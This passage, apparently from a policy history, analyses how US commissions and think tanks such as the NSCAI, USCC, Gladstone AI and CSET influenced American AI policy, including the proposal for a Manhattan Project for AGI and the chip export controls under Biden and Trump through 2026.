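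Congress had already decided that AI mattered to national security before the NSCAI's commissioners met, and its instructions to them contained part of the race argument. In 2018 it told them to study national competitiveness and how to keep a technological advantage, and to recommend ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" (National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, *Final Report*). A commission with those instructions was unlikely to conclude that the United States should slow down. In *AI and National Security*, Hendrix (2021) interviewed the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who had written about six premises that she thought the commission left unexamined.

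Members of Congress often help choose the commissioners whose reports they later receive. Senior members of six committees, including both armed services committees, picked 12 of the NSCAI's 15 commissioners. Elise Stefanik, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, introduced the bill to create the commission and later sponsored its proposals. Some legislators also serve on commissions. Jim Langevin, a Democrat on the same committee, sat on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same act as the NSCAI.

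Commissioners usually testify to congressional committees, whose staff then need text to put in a bill. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) wrote that text for them. Its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included a funding table and an appendix of legislative language, and its final report added draft executive orders.

The last step is usually the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The Institute for Law & AI calls it one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy. It can carry minor provisions that would never get a vote by themselves. In 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), negotiators released the final text on 8 December as an amendment to an unrelated bill. The House passed it two days later by 312 votes to 112, and the Senate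 on 17 December by 77 to 20. Few members can have read all of it before voting. A commission's proposal can therefore become law if a few committee members want it and nobody important objects.

### When commissions change policy

The political scientist Jordan Tama studied all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and the end of 2006, and concluded in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* that many had caused real reforms. Washington has a lower opinion of commissions. Tama repeats a reporter's joke that appointing an advisory commission is one of the two ways to bury something there.

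A crisis was the best predictor of whether a commission would lead to changes. Commissions that followed a disaster or scandal often did, even when politicians had created them to deflect blame, while those set up in quiet times to advance a policy usually didn't. Executive branch commissions did better than congressional ones, partly because they could start sooner and agree more easily, and narrow mandates did better than broad ones. Tama thinks a commission's power comes less from its expertise than from its political credibility. If prominent people from both parties agree on a proposal, other politicians can support it safely.

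Tama's example of a commission that changed policy is the one led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman. President George W. Bush set it up in 2004, after American inspectors found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, mainly to protect his re-election campaign. The commission made 74 proposals, including a national security service within the FBI and a new national security division in the Justice Department. The FBI's director opposed the first and Justice Department officials were split over the second, but Bush ordered both. A senior administration official told Tama that the White House had not considered changes on that scale before the report. An FBI official conceded that the bureau had resisted and had lost because of the commission. That admission is much better evidence of a commission's influence than anything available for the AI commissions.

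Tama's evidence on the other commissions is weaker. He counted a commission as successful if the government adopted its main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also asked the people he interviewed to rate commissions' impact from 1 to 5. *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of the book, gives the median score as 2.95 and the highest as 4.61, for the 9/11 Commission. Many of the 209 interviewees had served on commissions, so they had an interest in the work they were rating. One reviewer, Glenn Hastedt, asked where successful commissions get their ideas. The 9/11 Commission's best-known proposal, a director of national intelligence, dated back to at least a 1971 report.

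Tama's findings suggest that the NSCAI should have done badly, because Congress created it, no disaster prompted it, and its mandate was broad, running from basic research to the ethics of weapons. But its members were unanimous, as Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) records, and they campaigned hard for their proposals. Tama found that both help. His results don't apply directly to the USCC because he studied only temporary commissions.

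### What the NSCAI got

In March 2021 the commissioners described China as the first country since the Second World War to challenge American technological dominance in a way that threatened US economic and military power, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. They asked for $40 billion to expand AI research and development, calling it a "modest down payment", and expected federal spending on AI to reach hundreds of billions. Simonite (2021) reports in *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* that they presented AI as central to the country's safety and to competing with Chinese plans for dominance.

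Congress adopted most of the recommendations that people count as the commission's successes before the final report came out. The figure of 19 refers to recommendations in the defence act for 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the report. Trump had vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him. The credit therefore belongs to the commission's earlier memos, which few people outside Washington read.

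*National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* (Leishman, 2021) repeats the commission's count but doesn't list the recommendations. In such a count, a change to a staff exchange programme counts as much as a new agency. The count also means little without the number of recommendations that Congress turned down.

The commission kept pressing Congress to adopt its proposals after March. Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* describes its plan to use its remaining months to get them into the next defence bill. Langevin and Stefanik then secured nearly a dozen amendments based directly on NSCAI recommendations in the House committee's version, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA*. The final act also required the Pentagon to report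 on the commission's recommendations and on what the department was doing and spending to carry them out, a provision reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*. That requirement is unusually good evidence that Congress cared about the commission's report, although the Pentagon can satisfy it by submitting a report without carrying out the recommendations.

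The Future of Defense Task Force, a group of House members, also claimed credit for technology provisions in the same act. Its *Future of Defense Taskforce Implementation Report* (2023) listed a digital recruiting officer for the Pentagon, a defence science and technology strategy, and a commission on biotechnology. The NSCAI had also pressed for better recruitment of technical staff, and CNAS (2021) noted that the biotechnology commission's duties mirrored those of the "successful" NSCAI. If each body counts such provisions as its own, some will be counted more than once.

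The largest proposals did much worse. The commissioners wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, but in 2024 it was only around a tenth of that. They wanted an independent National Technology Foundation, but Congress instead gave the existing National Science Foundation a new technology directorate. They proposed a White House technology council chaired by the vice president, which Biden didn't create. ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats* reported that they also called for a Digital Service Academy modelled on the five military academies. The "Cyber and Digital Service Academy" that Congress created in the defence act for 2023 was a scholarship programme at existing universities.

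Chip subsidies are a weaker exception than they appear, because the policy already had powerful supporters when the commission endorsed it. Senators introduced a bill with subsidies and a tax credit for chip factories in June 2020, and the chip industry lobbied for it. The commission, which asked for tens of billions of dollars for the industry, may have taken some of the details from that bill. A chip shortage in 2021 left carmakers without parts, and in 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with more than $50 billion in chip funding.

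The commission's recommendations that were adopted mostly adjusted existing offices and programmes, as the finding about inertia in American cities would predict. Several helped companies with people on the commission. For instance, the commission recommended that the Pentagon build a platform for its AI projects, with computing from a pool of approved cloud companies. The commissioners included people from Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon's cloud business. That doesn't make it a bad idea, but the companies would presumably have lobbied for something like it without a commission.

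The commission's people may have mattered more than its provisions. Chris McGuire, for instance, went from its staff to the National Security Council, where he worked on chip controls.

### One provision, from memo to statute

The Pentagon opened its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 to spread AI through the armed forces. The centre's director reported to the chief information officer, who runs the department's computer networks and had limited power over the Army, Navy and Air Force. In March 2020 the NSCAI recommended that the director report to the department's top leadership. The defence act for 2021 made the director report to the deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second-in-command, and let the centre sign some of its own contracts.

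The dates are consistent with the commission having prompted the change, and it had supplied draft legislation with that batch of recommendations. The deputy secretary could have moved the centre at any time with a memo but hadn't, which suggests that the Pentagon needed outside pressure. That pressure could have come from another source. A RAND study of military AI, ordered by Congress and finished in December 2019, also found that the centre lacked the authority to do its job. Members of Congress who had read it might well have made the same change without the NSCAI, perhaps a year later.

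This is still one of the better candidates for a change that might not have happened without the commission, though it affected only who the centre reported to. The arrangement didn't last long. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the centre into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also reported to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the department placed that office under its head of research and engineering, one level down.

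### The "Manhattan Project" for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made AGI the subject of its first recommendation to Congress. Its *Recommendations* call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The executive branch would get broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority under American defence procurement rules, so suppliers would have to fill those orders first.

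The commissioners argued that China was catching up in AI (Snider 2024, *The New Cold War*). One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this in the commission's 793-page report. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely also pointed out that the 2030 target for the AI industry in China's 2017 plan was only a little above what market forecasters already expected. A government that thought it was about to build AGI would presumably have aimed higher.

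Lovely also found mistakes. The commissioners referred to a non-existent "ChatGPT-3" and called OpenAI a model. In a single sentence, they defined AGI both as systems "as good as or better than" people at everything and as systems that would outdo the sharpest minds at every task, so it isn't clear what the programme would have to achieve. These errors suggest that nobody with technical knowledge had checked the proposal for a wartime-style mobilisation, though they don't make the recommendation wrong.

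Lovely compared the report to the missile gap, but the USCC's claim about what Chinese leaders intended is harder to disprove than the Gaither panel's missile forecast, which satellites could later check.

Two commissioners answered questions about the proposal in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Michael Kuiken, who had suggested the idea to his colleagues, said he had told them to assume China could surprise them at any time and not to rely on intelligence agencies to warn them. Asked about losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. The other commissioner, Randall Schriver, was more worried about complacency than about weak regulation.

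Kuiken's first point is reasonable, since the United States has both overestimated and underestimated its rivals. But it is too broad an argument for this programme. If a lack of evidence that China is racing is no reason to hold back, then nothing China refrained from doing could count against the programme. And preferring an American AGI to a Chinese one doesn't address the fear that neither government could control AGI.

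Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, asked what the United States would do with its lead if it got AGI a year before China and China then started a crash programme of its own. The commissioners had left this question open. Gwern couldn't see what use the year would be unless Washington was willing to sabotage or attack the Chinese effort. He also relayed impressions from Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science. After meeting officials and investors there, Hsu said China had no such programme and expected to catch up cheaply if the Americans succeeded. This is one visitor's account from 2024, but Hsu is more inclined to overstate Chinese science than to understate it.

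### Did "Situational Awareness" inspire it?

In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, an online forum discussion, one reader blamed Aschenbrenner's essay for the USCC's Manhattan Project-style proposal, because many important people had read the essay and he had promoted it heavily. The essay came out in June 2024, five months before the USCC's report, which was early enough to have influenced it.

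However, Schmidt's SCSP had published a strategy in May, before Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, that called for a collective national effort to win the AGI race. The strategy cited the original Manhattan Project, the space race and the Covid vaccines as models. The USCC could have taken the idea from SCSP, from Aschenbrenner, or from the AI companies' own talk of AGI. Americans also call almost any large, urgent programme a "Manhattan Project", so the USCC's use of the phrase is weak evidence of where it got the idea.

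The more unusual details suggest a source other than the essay. A specialist in defence procurement would think of a DX rating and multiyear contracting authority, and Kuiken had worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee before he became Chuck Schumer's national security adviser. He told Axios that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed", which sounds as if he was responding to a general mood that Aschenbrenner may have contributed to. Without the essay, the commission might have used different language or ranked AGI lower on its list, but the proposal had at least one other likely source.

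By March 2025 Schmidt himself was opposing a crash programme of this kind, in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

### What happened to the proposals

The commissioners took their report to lawmakers and officials in early 2025. Counting adopted proposals can be misleading, as the fate of four of their ten main recommendations shows.

| Proposal of November 2024 | What happened | Earlier pressure for it |
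|---|---|---|
| A programme to reach AGI first | Congress left it out of the defence act for 2026 | SCSP's strategy of May 2024 |
| End duty-free entry for parcels under $800 | Trump ended it for Chinese goods in May 2025; Congress voted in July to repeal it from 2027 | Biden's administration proposed limits in September 2024 |
| An office to restrict American investment in China | The defence act for 2026 wrote investment limits into law | Biden ordered such limits in August 2023 |
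| Repeal China's normal trade status | Congress had not done so by the end of 2025 | Members had introduced several bills |

The commission could claim the second and third proposals as successes, but both policies were under way before it reported. Congress didn't adopt the AGI programme, the most original of the four. A fifth proposal was to restrict or ban imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots. The House's defence bill for 2027 contains a related but much narrower measure. Section 163, as listed by the bill-tracking site Bill Sponsor, would prohibit the procurement and use of humanoid robots from foreign adversaries. The House bill isn't law.

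In the defence act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study where advanced AI, including AGI, is heading and what it would mean for the armed forces. The USCC may have helped make the term AGI respectable in Congress, but by 2025 members had also heard about AGI from the heads of the companies trying to build it. A study committee is a cautious response to a call for mobilisation, and Congress could just as naturally have set one up in response to people who wanted to slow down.

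The idea kept some political appeal. In a speech quoted by Foreign Policy, Democratic Senator Elissa Slotkin called for a Manhattan Project-like effort on AI and said the United States was in "a tech race with China".

In November 2025, a year after the USCC's report, Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. He told the Energy Department to bring together its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and to train AI models for research. The order resembles the USCC's proposal mostly in that comparison. It didn't make AGI the goal, and it had no DX rating. The Energy Department had also published plans for an initiative with much the same elements in July 2024, under Biden, and Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, had been calling AI the next Manhattan Project since early 2025. The department's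 own plans are a more likely source than the commission's report, though an early draft of the order or an email from a commissioner could show otherwise.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) moved on to other technologies in 2025, when it asked Congress to set a national goal of being first in quantum computing by 2030. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026 with Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair, gave AI a full chapter. The chapter uses the language of the diffusion race to describe China's attempt to control the whole AI stack, "from Wafer to Weights". The report came out too late to have shaped either chamber's first draft of the 2027 defence bill, so any match between the report and those drafts is not evidence of its influence.

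### A report that Washington set aside

Not every official report on AI called for the government to go faster. In November 2022 the State Department hired Gladstone AI, a tiny consultancy run by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, to study the security risks of advanced AI under a contract worth about $250,000. The brothers and their colleagues spoke to more than 200 people in government, AI companies and research. Their action plan, delivered in February 2024, warned that AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species".

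"Defense in Depth", Gladstone AI's report for the State Department, proposed that Congress make it illegal to train models with more than a set amount of computing power without a licence, and that a new federal agency set the limit. It also recommended tighter controls on chips, more money for AI safety research, and that the government consider outlawing the release of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences. The State Department said in the report that the views were not necessarily its own.

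Neither Biden nor Congress created the agency or the licence. In July 2024 Biden's Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights for the time being, and Trump's Action Plan later promoted them. Parts of Gladstone's plan resemble real policies, but the dates don't suggest that the plan led to them. Biden had imposed chip controls the month before the State Department signed the contract, and his executive order of October 2023 had already required developers to report on models trained above a computing threshold. The consultants could have influenced that order through their conversations with officials, though many other people were proposing thresholds at the time.

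Gladstone had almost none of the advantages that Tama associates with success. Its authors weren't prominent politicians from both parties, no committee chairman had appointed them or stood ready to sponsor their bill, and there had been no disaster. When the plan came out, Gregory Allen of CSIS predicted that the government was very unlikely to adopt the training limit without some outside shock. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents may have been the start of such a shock. If Congress ever licenses frontier models, historians should check whether the drafters consulted Gladstone's plan.

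## Chip export controls under Biden and Trump

People credit think tanks with America's chip controls more often than with any other AI policy. The controls are a good test of that claim because the advice has changed much less than the policy. Since about 2019, researchers at CSET, and later at CNAS and RAND, have mostly told Washington to keep the best chips and the machines that make them out of China. Biden's officials did this and went further. Trump's officials restricted one chip, allowed its sale again three months later, approved sales of a better one, and then limited Chinese companies' access to chips in other countries.

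In the first half of 2025 the United States got a new president and new technology advisers, and China began using its hold on rare earths, metals that American factories need, as a bargaining tool. Any of these could explain a change in policy, so comparing Biden's policy with Trump's doesn't isolate the cause. The policy swings within Trump's second term are more informative because the president stayed the same.

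### From the think tanks to the White House

Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan worked for Jason Matheny at CSET, where they helped write reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control of chips and chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire led research at the NSCAI. By 2021 all five were working for Biden, spread across the National Security Council and the White House science office, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. The WIRED account relayed by Transformer is much the same.

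Chhabra did the most to turn the idea into a rule. He had to get the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in". This testimony is fairly credible because Commerce often wanted looser rules than the White House, so its officials had no obvious reason to flatter him.

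The NSCAI's final report can't have prompted the work on equipment controls. Biden's team had people start that work during the transition, before he took office in January 2021, and the commission didn't publish the report until March, though its 2020 memos had covered some of the same ground. CSET's papers on chips began in 2019, early enough to have influenced the work, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

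The instruction also complicates the claim that outsiders talked the White House into the policy. Somebody senior wanted equipment controls before these people joined the government, and may have hired them for that reason. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by a critic of the controls, claims that former CSET officials "heavily influenced" the thinking of Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, but it doesn't describe an occasion on which they changed his mind. More usefully, it says that controls on computing power were first proposed by people worried about anyone misusing AI, and that around 2021 and 2022 the worry narrowed to China.

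### What the reports proposed and what Biden imposed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the rule on 7 October 2022. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called it the most expansive export control action in decades. The rule went well beyond what the NSCAI had asked for.

| | NSCAI's final report, 2021 | The rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
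| Aim | Stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips | Keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan) |
| Chipmaking machines | Refuse China the advanced machines it would need to print circuits at 16 nanometres or below | Refuse most equipment and American help to Chinese-owned factories working at 16 or 14 nanometres or below |
| AI chips | Control them by use, mainly to prevent mass surveillance | Refuse the most powerful ones to every buyer in China |
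| Allies | Act together with Japan and the Netherlands | Act first, then press them to follow |

The 16-nanometre threshold in Biden's controls matches the one in the NSCAI report, but that doesn't prove the report influenced the controls. (The figure names a generation of chipmaking, and smaller is more advanced.) Biden's officials didn't simply inherit the number from the first Trump administration, which drew the line at 10 nanometres when it restricted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, in December 2020. But 16 nanometres is roughly where manufacturers switched to finFETs, a three-dimensional kind of transistor, and a factory that can't make finFETs will struggle to make anything more advanced, as Lawfare explains. An engineer could therefore have chosen the same threshold without reading the report. McGuire had also worked for the commission before he worked on the controls, so any influence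 could have been his rather than the report's.

The ban on AI chips matters more, and it isn't in the commission's report. CSET's papers, too, had concentrated on chipmaking machines and mostly recommended controlling chips by buyer and purpose. The Wire China describes the chip ban as an extension of the original equipment plan. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis said one of the biggest surprises of October 2022 was that the United States would not sell AI chips to China at all. The officials seem to have developed that part of the policy after they took office. They also applied the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington block goods made abroad with American technology.

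On 16 September 2022, Sullivan said it was no longer enough to stay "a couple of generations ahead" of China, which had been the NSCAI's goal. He was speaking at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, the commission's successor. Biden had signed off on the controls by early 2022, so the speech explained a decision he had already made, though it is sometimes treated as the doctrine behind them.

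### Other reasons for the controls

The method behind the chip controls came from the first Trump administration. In 2019 it put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that can't buy American technology without a licence. Suppliers got round the ban by shipping from factories outside the United States. The administration responded in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which could stop even the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It also pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of ASML's best chipmaking machines. McGuire says that at the NSCAI "we realized we had a chokepoint", and that Trump's officials had shown how to use it. Because of the Huawei case, CSET and the NSCAI were recommending a tool that had already been tried.

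The official justification for the controls was military use of American chips, a concern that predated CSET. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from supplying Chinese supercomputing centres because of their work on nuclear weapons. CSET researchers later searched Chinese military purchase records and found that nearly all the AI chips they could identify were American designs. They published these findings in June 2022, too late to affect a decision Biden had made months earlier, though the findings may have helped his officials defend it.

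Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, calls the military argument for the controls "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He thinks the controls were always about economic competition. Biden's instructions partly support this view. Former officials told The Wire China that Biden wanted narrow controls but told his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China generally. Ball joined the government only in 2025, so he did not see first-hand what Biden's advisers believed.

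CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) observed that people had discussed the scope of the controls much more than their timing, and asked why the administration hadn't waited for its allies. The Wire China's interviews give part of the answer. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and China responded by firing missiles into the waters around the island. A former official says this made steps already under way "all the more urgent". Later that month the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its two best AI chips to China. According to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, companies disclosed part of the policy on 1 September, five weeks before the government released the rule.

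On this evidence, the staff mattered more than their reports. Some form of equipment control would probably have come anyway, because the previous administration had already started on it and Biden's team wanted it from the beginning. The blanket ban on AI chips depended much more on who was in office, and it is hard to credit to a report that didn't propose it. The reports may still have been necessary indirectly. Writing them gave a small group time to learn an obscure supply chain, and the results helped Sullivan identify people to hire. Gregory Allen, though he works at CSIS, a competing think tank, calls CSET and the NSCAI the two most influential outside institutions in thinking through the options. He is describing their role in preparing the options, which doesn't establish who made the choice.

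Two other organisations, Horizon and RAND, probably don't deserve the credit they get for the 2022 controls. The Horizon fellowships, which placed AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks, started only in 2022, after Biden had approved the policy. Matheny, RAND's best-known link to the controls, took over there only that summer. RAND researchers did play a large part in later arguments about chips. According to Transformer, Amodei also credited the "entente" strategy in his 2024 essay to an unpublished RAND draft.

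### Where to draw the line

The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange, kept most of the processing power, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended the rule to cover them. The department, under Gina Raimondo, had proposed letting Nvidia sell something "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the White House and the other three agencies refused, according to one of The Wire China's sources.

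Nvidia lobbied against the controls under Biden, with little success. "They wanted no line to be drawn," a former senior Commerce official recalls, adding that the company might have done better by arguing about where to draw it. The makers of chipmaking machines took that approach. They sent Congress and the agencies a great many letters but also helped officials write targeted rules, and they kept selling a great deal in China. Nvidia's Chinese revenue still almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, though China's share of its sales fell from 21 to 13 per cent.

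Nvidia then designed the H20, which was slow enough to comply with the new limits but had fast memory. The fast memory made it good at inference, the work of running a trained model to answer users' questions. Biden's officials say they would eventually have banned it.

### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, adversaries could not buy them at all, and everyone else could buy them within limits. Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the effect less dramatic than it looked, since most of the world's AI computing power was already in the United States. It still expected the rule to make large data centres harder to plan in the middle tier and to encourage companies to build them in America instead.

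The officials who wrote the rule feared that Chinese companies would get chips through third countries. Michael Horowitz, who worked on it at the Pentagon, says that more American technology leaks to China when there is more of it abroad, but that tighter limits leave more room for Chinese suppliers. Think tanks could inform the choice by estimating smuggling, but deciding how much leakage to accept in return for sales was a political judgement.

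Nvidia immediately attacked the rule as a "regulatory morass". Anthropic supported it that spring and asked for some limits to be tighter. Sacks already held the diffusion view of the race and wrote in May that "to win the AI race, the Biden AI diffusion rule must go". Five days later, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. Trump was in the Gulf that week, making deals to supply Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates with chips that the rule would have rationed. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the decision "a great reversal of a wrong policy", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). The Gulf deals and an adviser who already agreed with Huang are enough to explain the decision.

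### The H20, restricted and released

Trump's first big decision on chip sales to China went against Nvidia. In April 2025 his administration required a licence for the H20, days after Huang had dined with Trump at Mar-a-Lago. Nvidia had no grace period to fill its orders and no other buyers for the chip, so it wrote down $4.5 billion of inventory, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025).

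Advocates of the controls could count the H20 restriction as a success. In his January essay on DeepSeek, Amodei had complained that the company owned many chips that Washington should have banned but hadn't. But members of both parties also wanted to stop H20 sales to China, and R1 had caused widespread alarm at the same time, so the restriction is weak evidence that his essay had any effect.

The administration let the sales resume in July and in August agreed to take 15 per cent of the revenue in exchange, with similar terms for Nvidia's rival AMD. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), it took Huang's personal lobbying to change Trump's mind. Huang made the same argument as Sacks. The article notes that when the White House asked for comments on its AI strategy in March, no major technology company had dared to suggest giving China access to leading American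 AI hardware, so the written submissions were a poor guide to the policy that followed.

Trump's description of the H20 may also reflect Nvidia's influence. He called it "an old chip" and "obsolete", and two analysts told The Wire China that this was distinctly similar to what Nvidia had been saying in private. The similarity alone proves little, because anyone might call a chip old. But Trump had just been talking to Huang, and he told reporters that Huang was probably coming back to discuss a better chip.

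Huang's access to Trump can't be the whole explanation, because he also had it in April and lost. By July, China had restricted rare earths, and Washington was trading export controls to get them back. Washington restricted chip design software in May, then lifted the restriction in July after Beijing agreed to resume some rare earth sales. A former official who worked under Biden and in the first Trump administration told The Wire China that the second one wouldn't do much on export controls until the president had most of the trade deal he wanted.

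The officials who would have objected from inside the government had also gone. In April Trump dismissed David Feith, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, after meeting the far-right activist Laura Loomer. The White House later closed Feith's directorate, which Chhabra had run under Biden. BIS lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who worked on export policy and licences. One former official compared the result to running nuclear non-proliferation policy "with no physicists". Under Haas's theory, policy should drift gradually after such departures, but here the shift took about three months.

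In late July, two weeks after Nvidia announced that sales would resume, former officials and other security experts, some of them from Trump's first administration, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to call the release "a strategic misstep". The letter could have persuaded Trump to reverse his decision, but it came too late to influence the original one. Nobody on either side seems to have asked for the 15 per cent. Trump said he had wanted 20 per cent and Huang had talked him down.

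In March 2025, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published a report on chip smuggling. Within an hour, Nvidia asked him for a meeting. Hammond says the company's representatives insisted that there was no evidence of smuggling. This suggests that Nvidia thought a think-tank report could hurt it. Since Nvidia had every reason to know whether such reports matter, its reaction is some evidence that they do.

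### The H200 and what China actually bought

By September 2025 both sides were making their case in public. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* reported that Amodei told a Washington audience that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". At the same event Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, said he measured success in the race by market share, a measure that would count chip sales to China as gains. Krishnan, who was among the people deciding the question, had also dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent, which was a premise of Amodei's warning.

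Trump did listen to some objections. That October, senior advisers including Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly talked him out of discussing with Xi a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Khan and RAND's Lennart Heim had been warning publicly about such a sale. Heim calculated that even a half-strength version of the next chip would beat the H100, and Khan argued that Chinese buyers could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. Rubio's staff may have read these warnings, or he and the other advisers may have reached the same view from their own intelligence briefings.

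On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. Huang had been at the White House the week before. The H200 was a generation behind Blackwell but far more powerful than the H20. In January 2026 Commerce put the change into a rule that replaced the usual refusal with case-by-case review. A few days later, at Davos, Amodei compared the policy to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

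BIS approved fewer chips than either side had expected. By 11 May 2026 it had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures cited in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. Tencent had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. The Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

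Nvidia says it made only "limited shipments" under its export approvals, and by November 2026 it had stopped them, though it still had approvals it could use. Neither company has published a total. Beijing's wish to build up its own chipmakers, which had already cut demand for the H20, seems to have done more to keep H200s out of China than anything the experts wrote to Lutnick.

### Congress's chip bills

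The Senate tried to restrict the sales by including the GAIN AI Act in its defence bill for 2026. The act would have made chipmakers offer their best chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia and Sacks opposed it, and Huang said in December 2025 that it would do more harm than the Diffusion Rule. Negotiators left it out of the final bill.

The Remote Access Security Act would have given BIS clear power to stop Chinese companies from renting time in other countries on advanced chips they couldn't buy. The House passed it by a large majority in January 2026, but it had not become law by that November. Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* reports that several members then called for tougher chip laws. Votes in one chamber show that the frontier view has many supporters in Congress, but few of its chip proposals have become law.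 The executive has made almost every decision in this area since 2022.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The House bill addressed a gap that dated back at least to October 2023, when BIS barred exports to third countries of advanced chips meant "for an entity" headquartered in China but didn't say whether renting out the chips counted. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of advanced chips, largely because data centres there could serve Chinese customers. CSET had examined ways to control cloud access to advanced chips in May 2023, before most of this happened.

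BIS released a 132-page chip export rule on 16 November 2026, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The limit also applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are, and a refusal to answer counts against the data centre. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies.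 Advanced chips for five countries with a high risk of diversion (the four above and Brazil) also need licences, though American companies that report on the chips are exempt. The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from a rule this way, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*, which summarises the South China Morning Post. The legal reasoning also suggests that BIS didn't write the rule itself. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that renting out computing power wasn't an export, and it had supported the House bill, apparently because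 it thought it needed a new law to act. BIS now says that such rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023.

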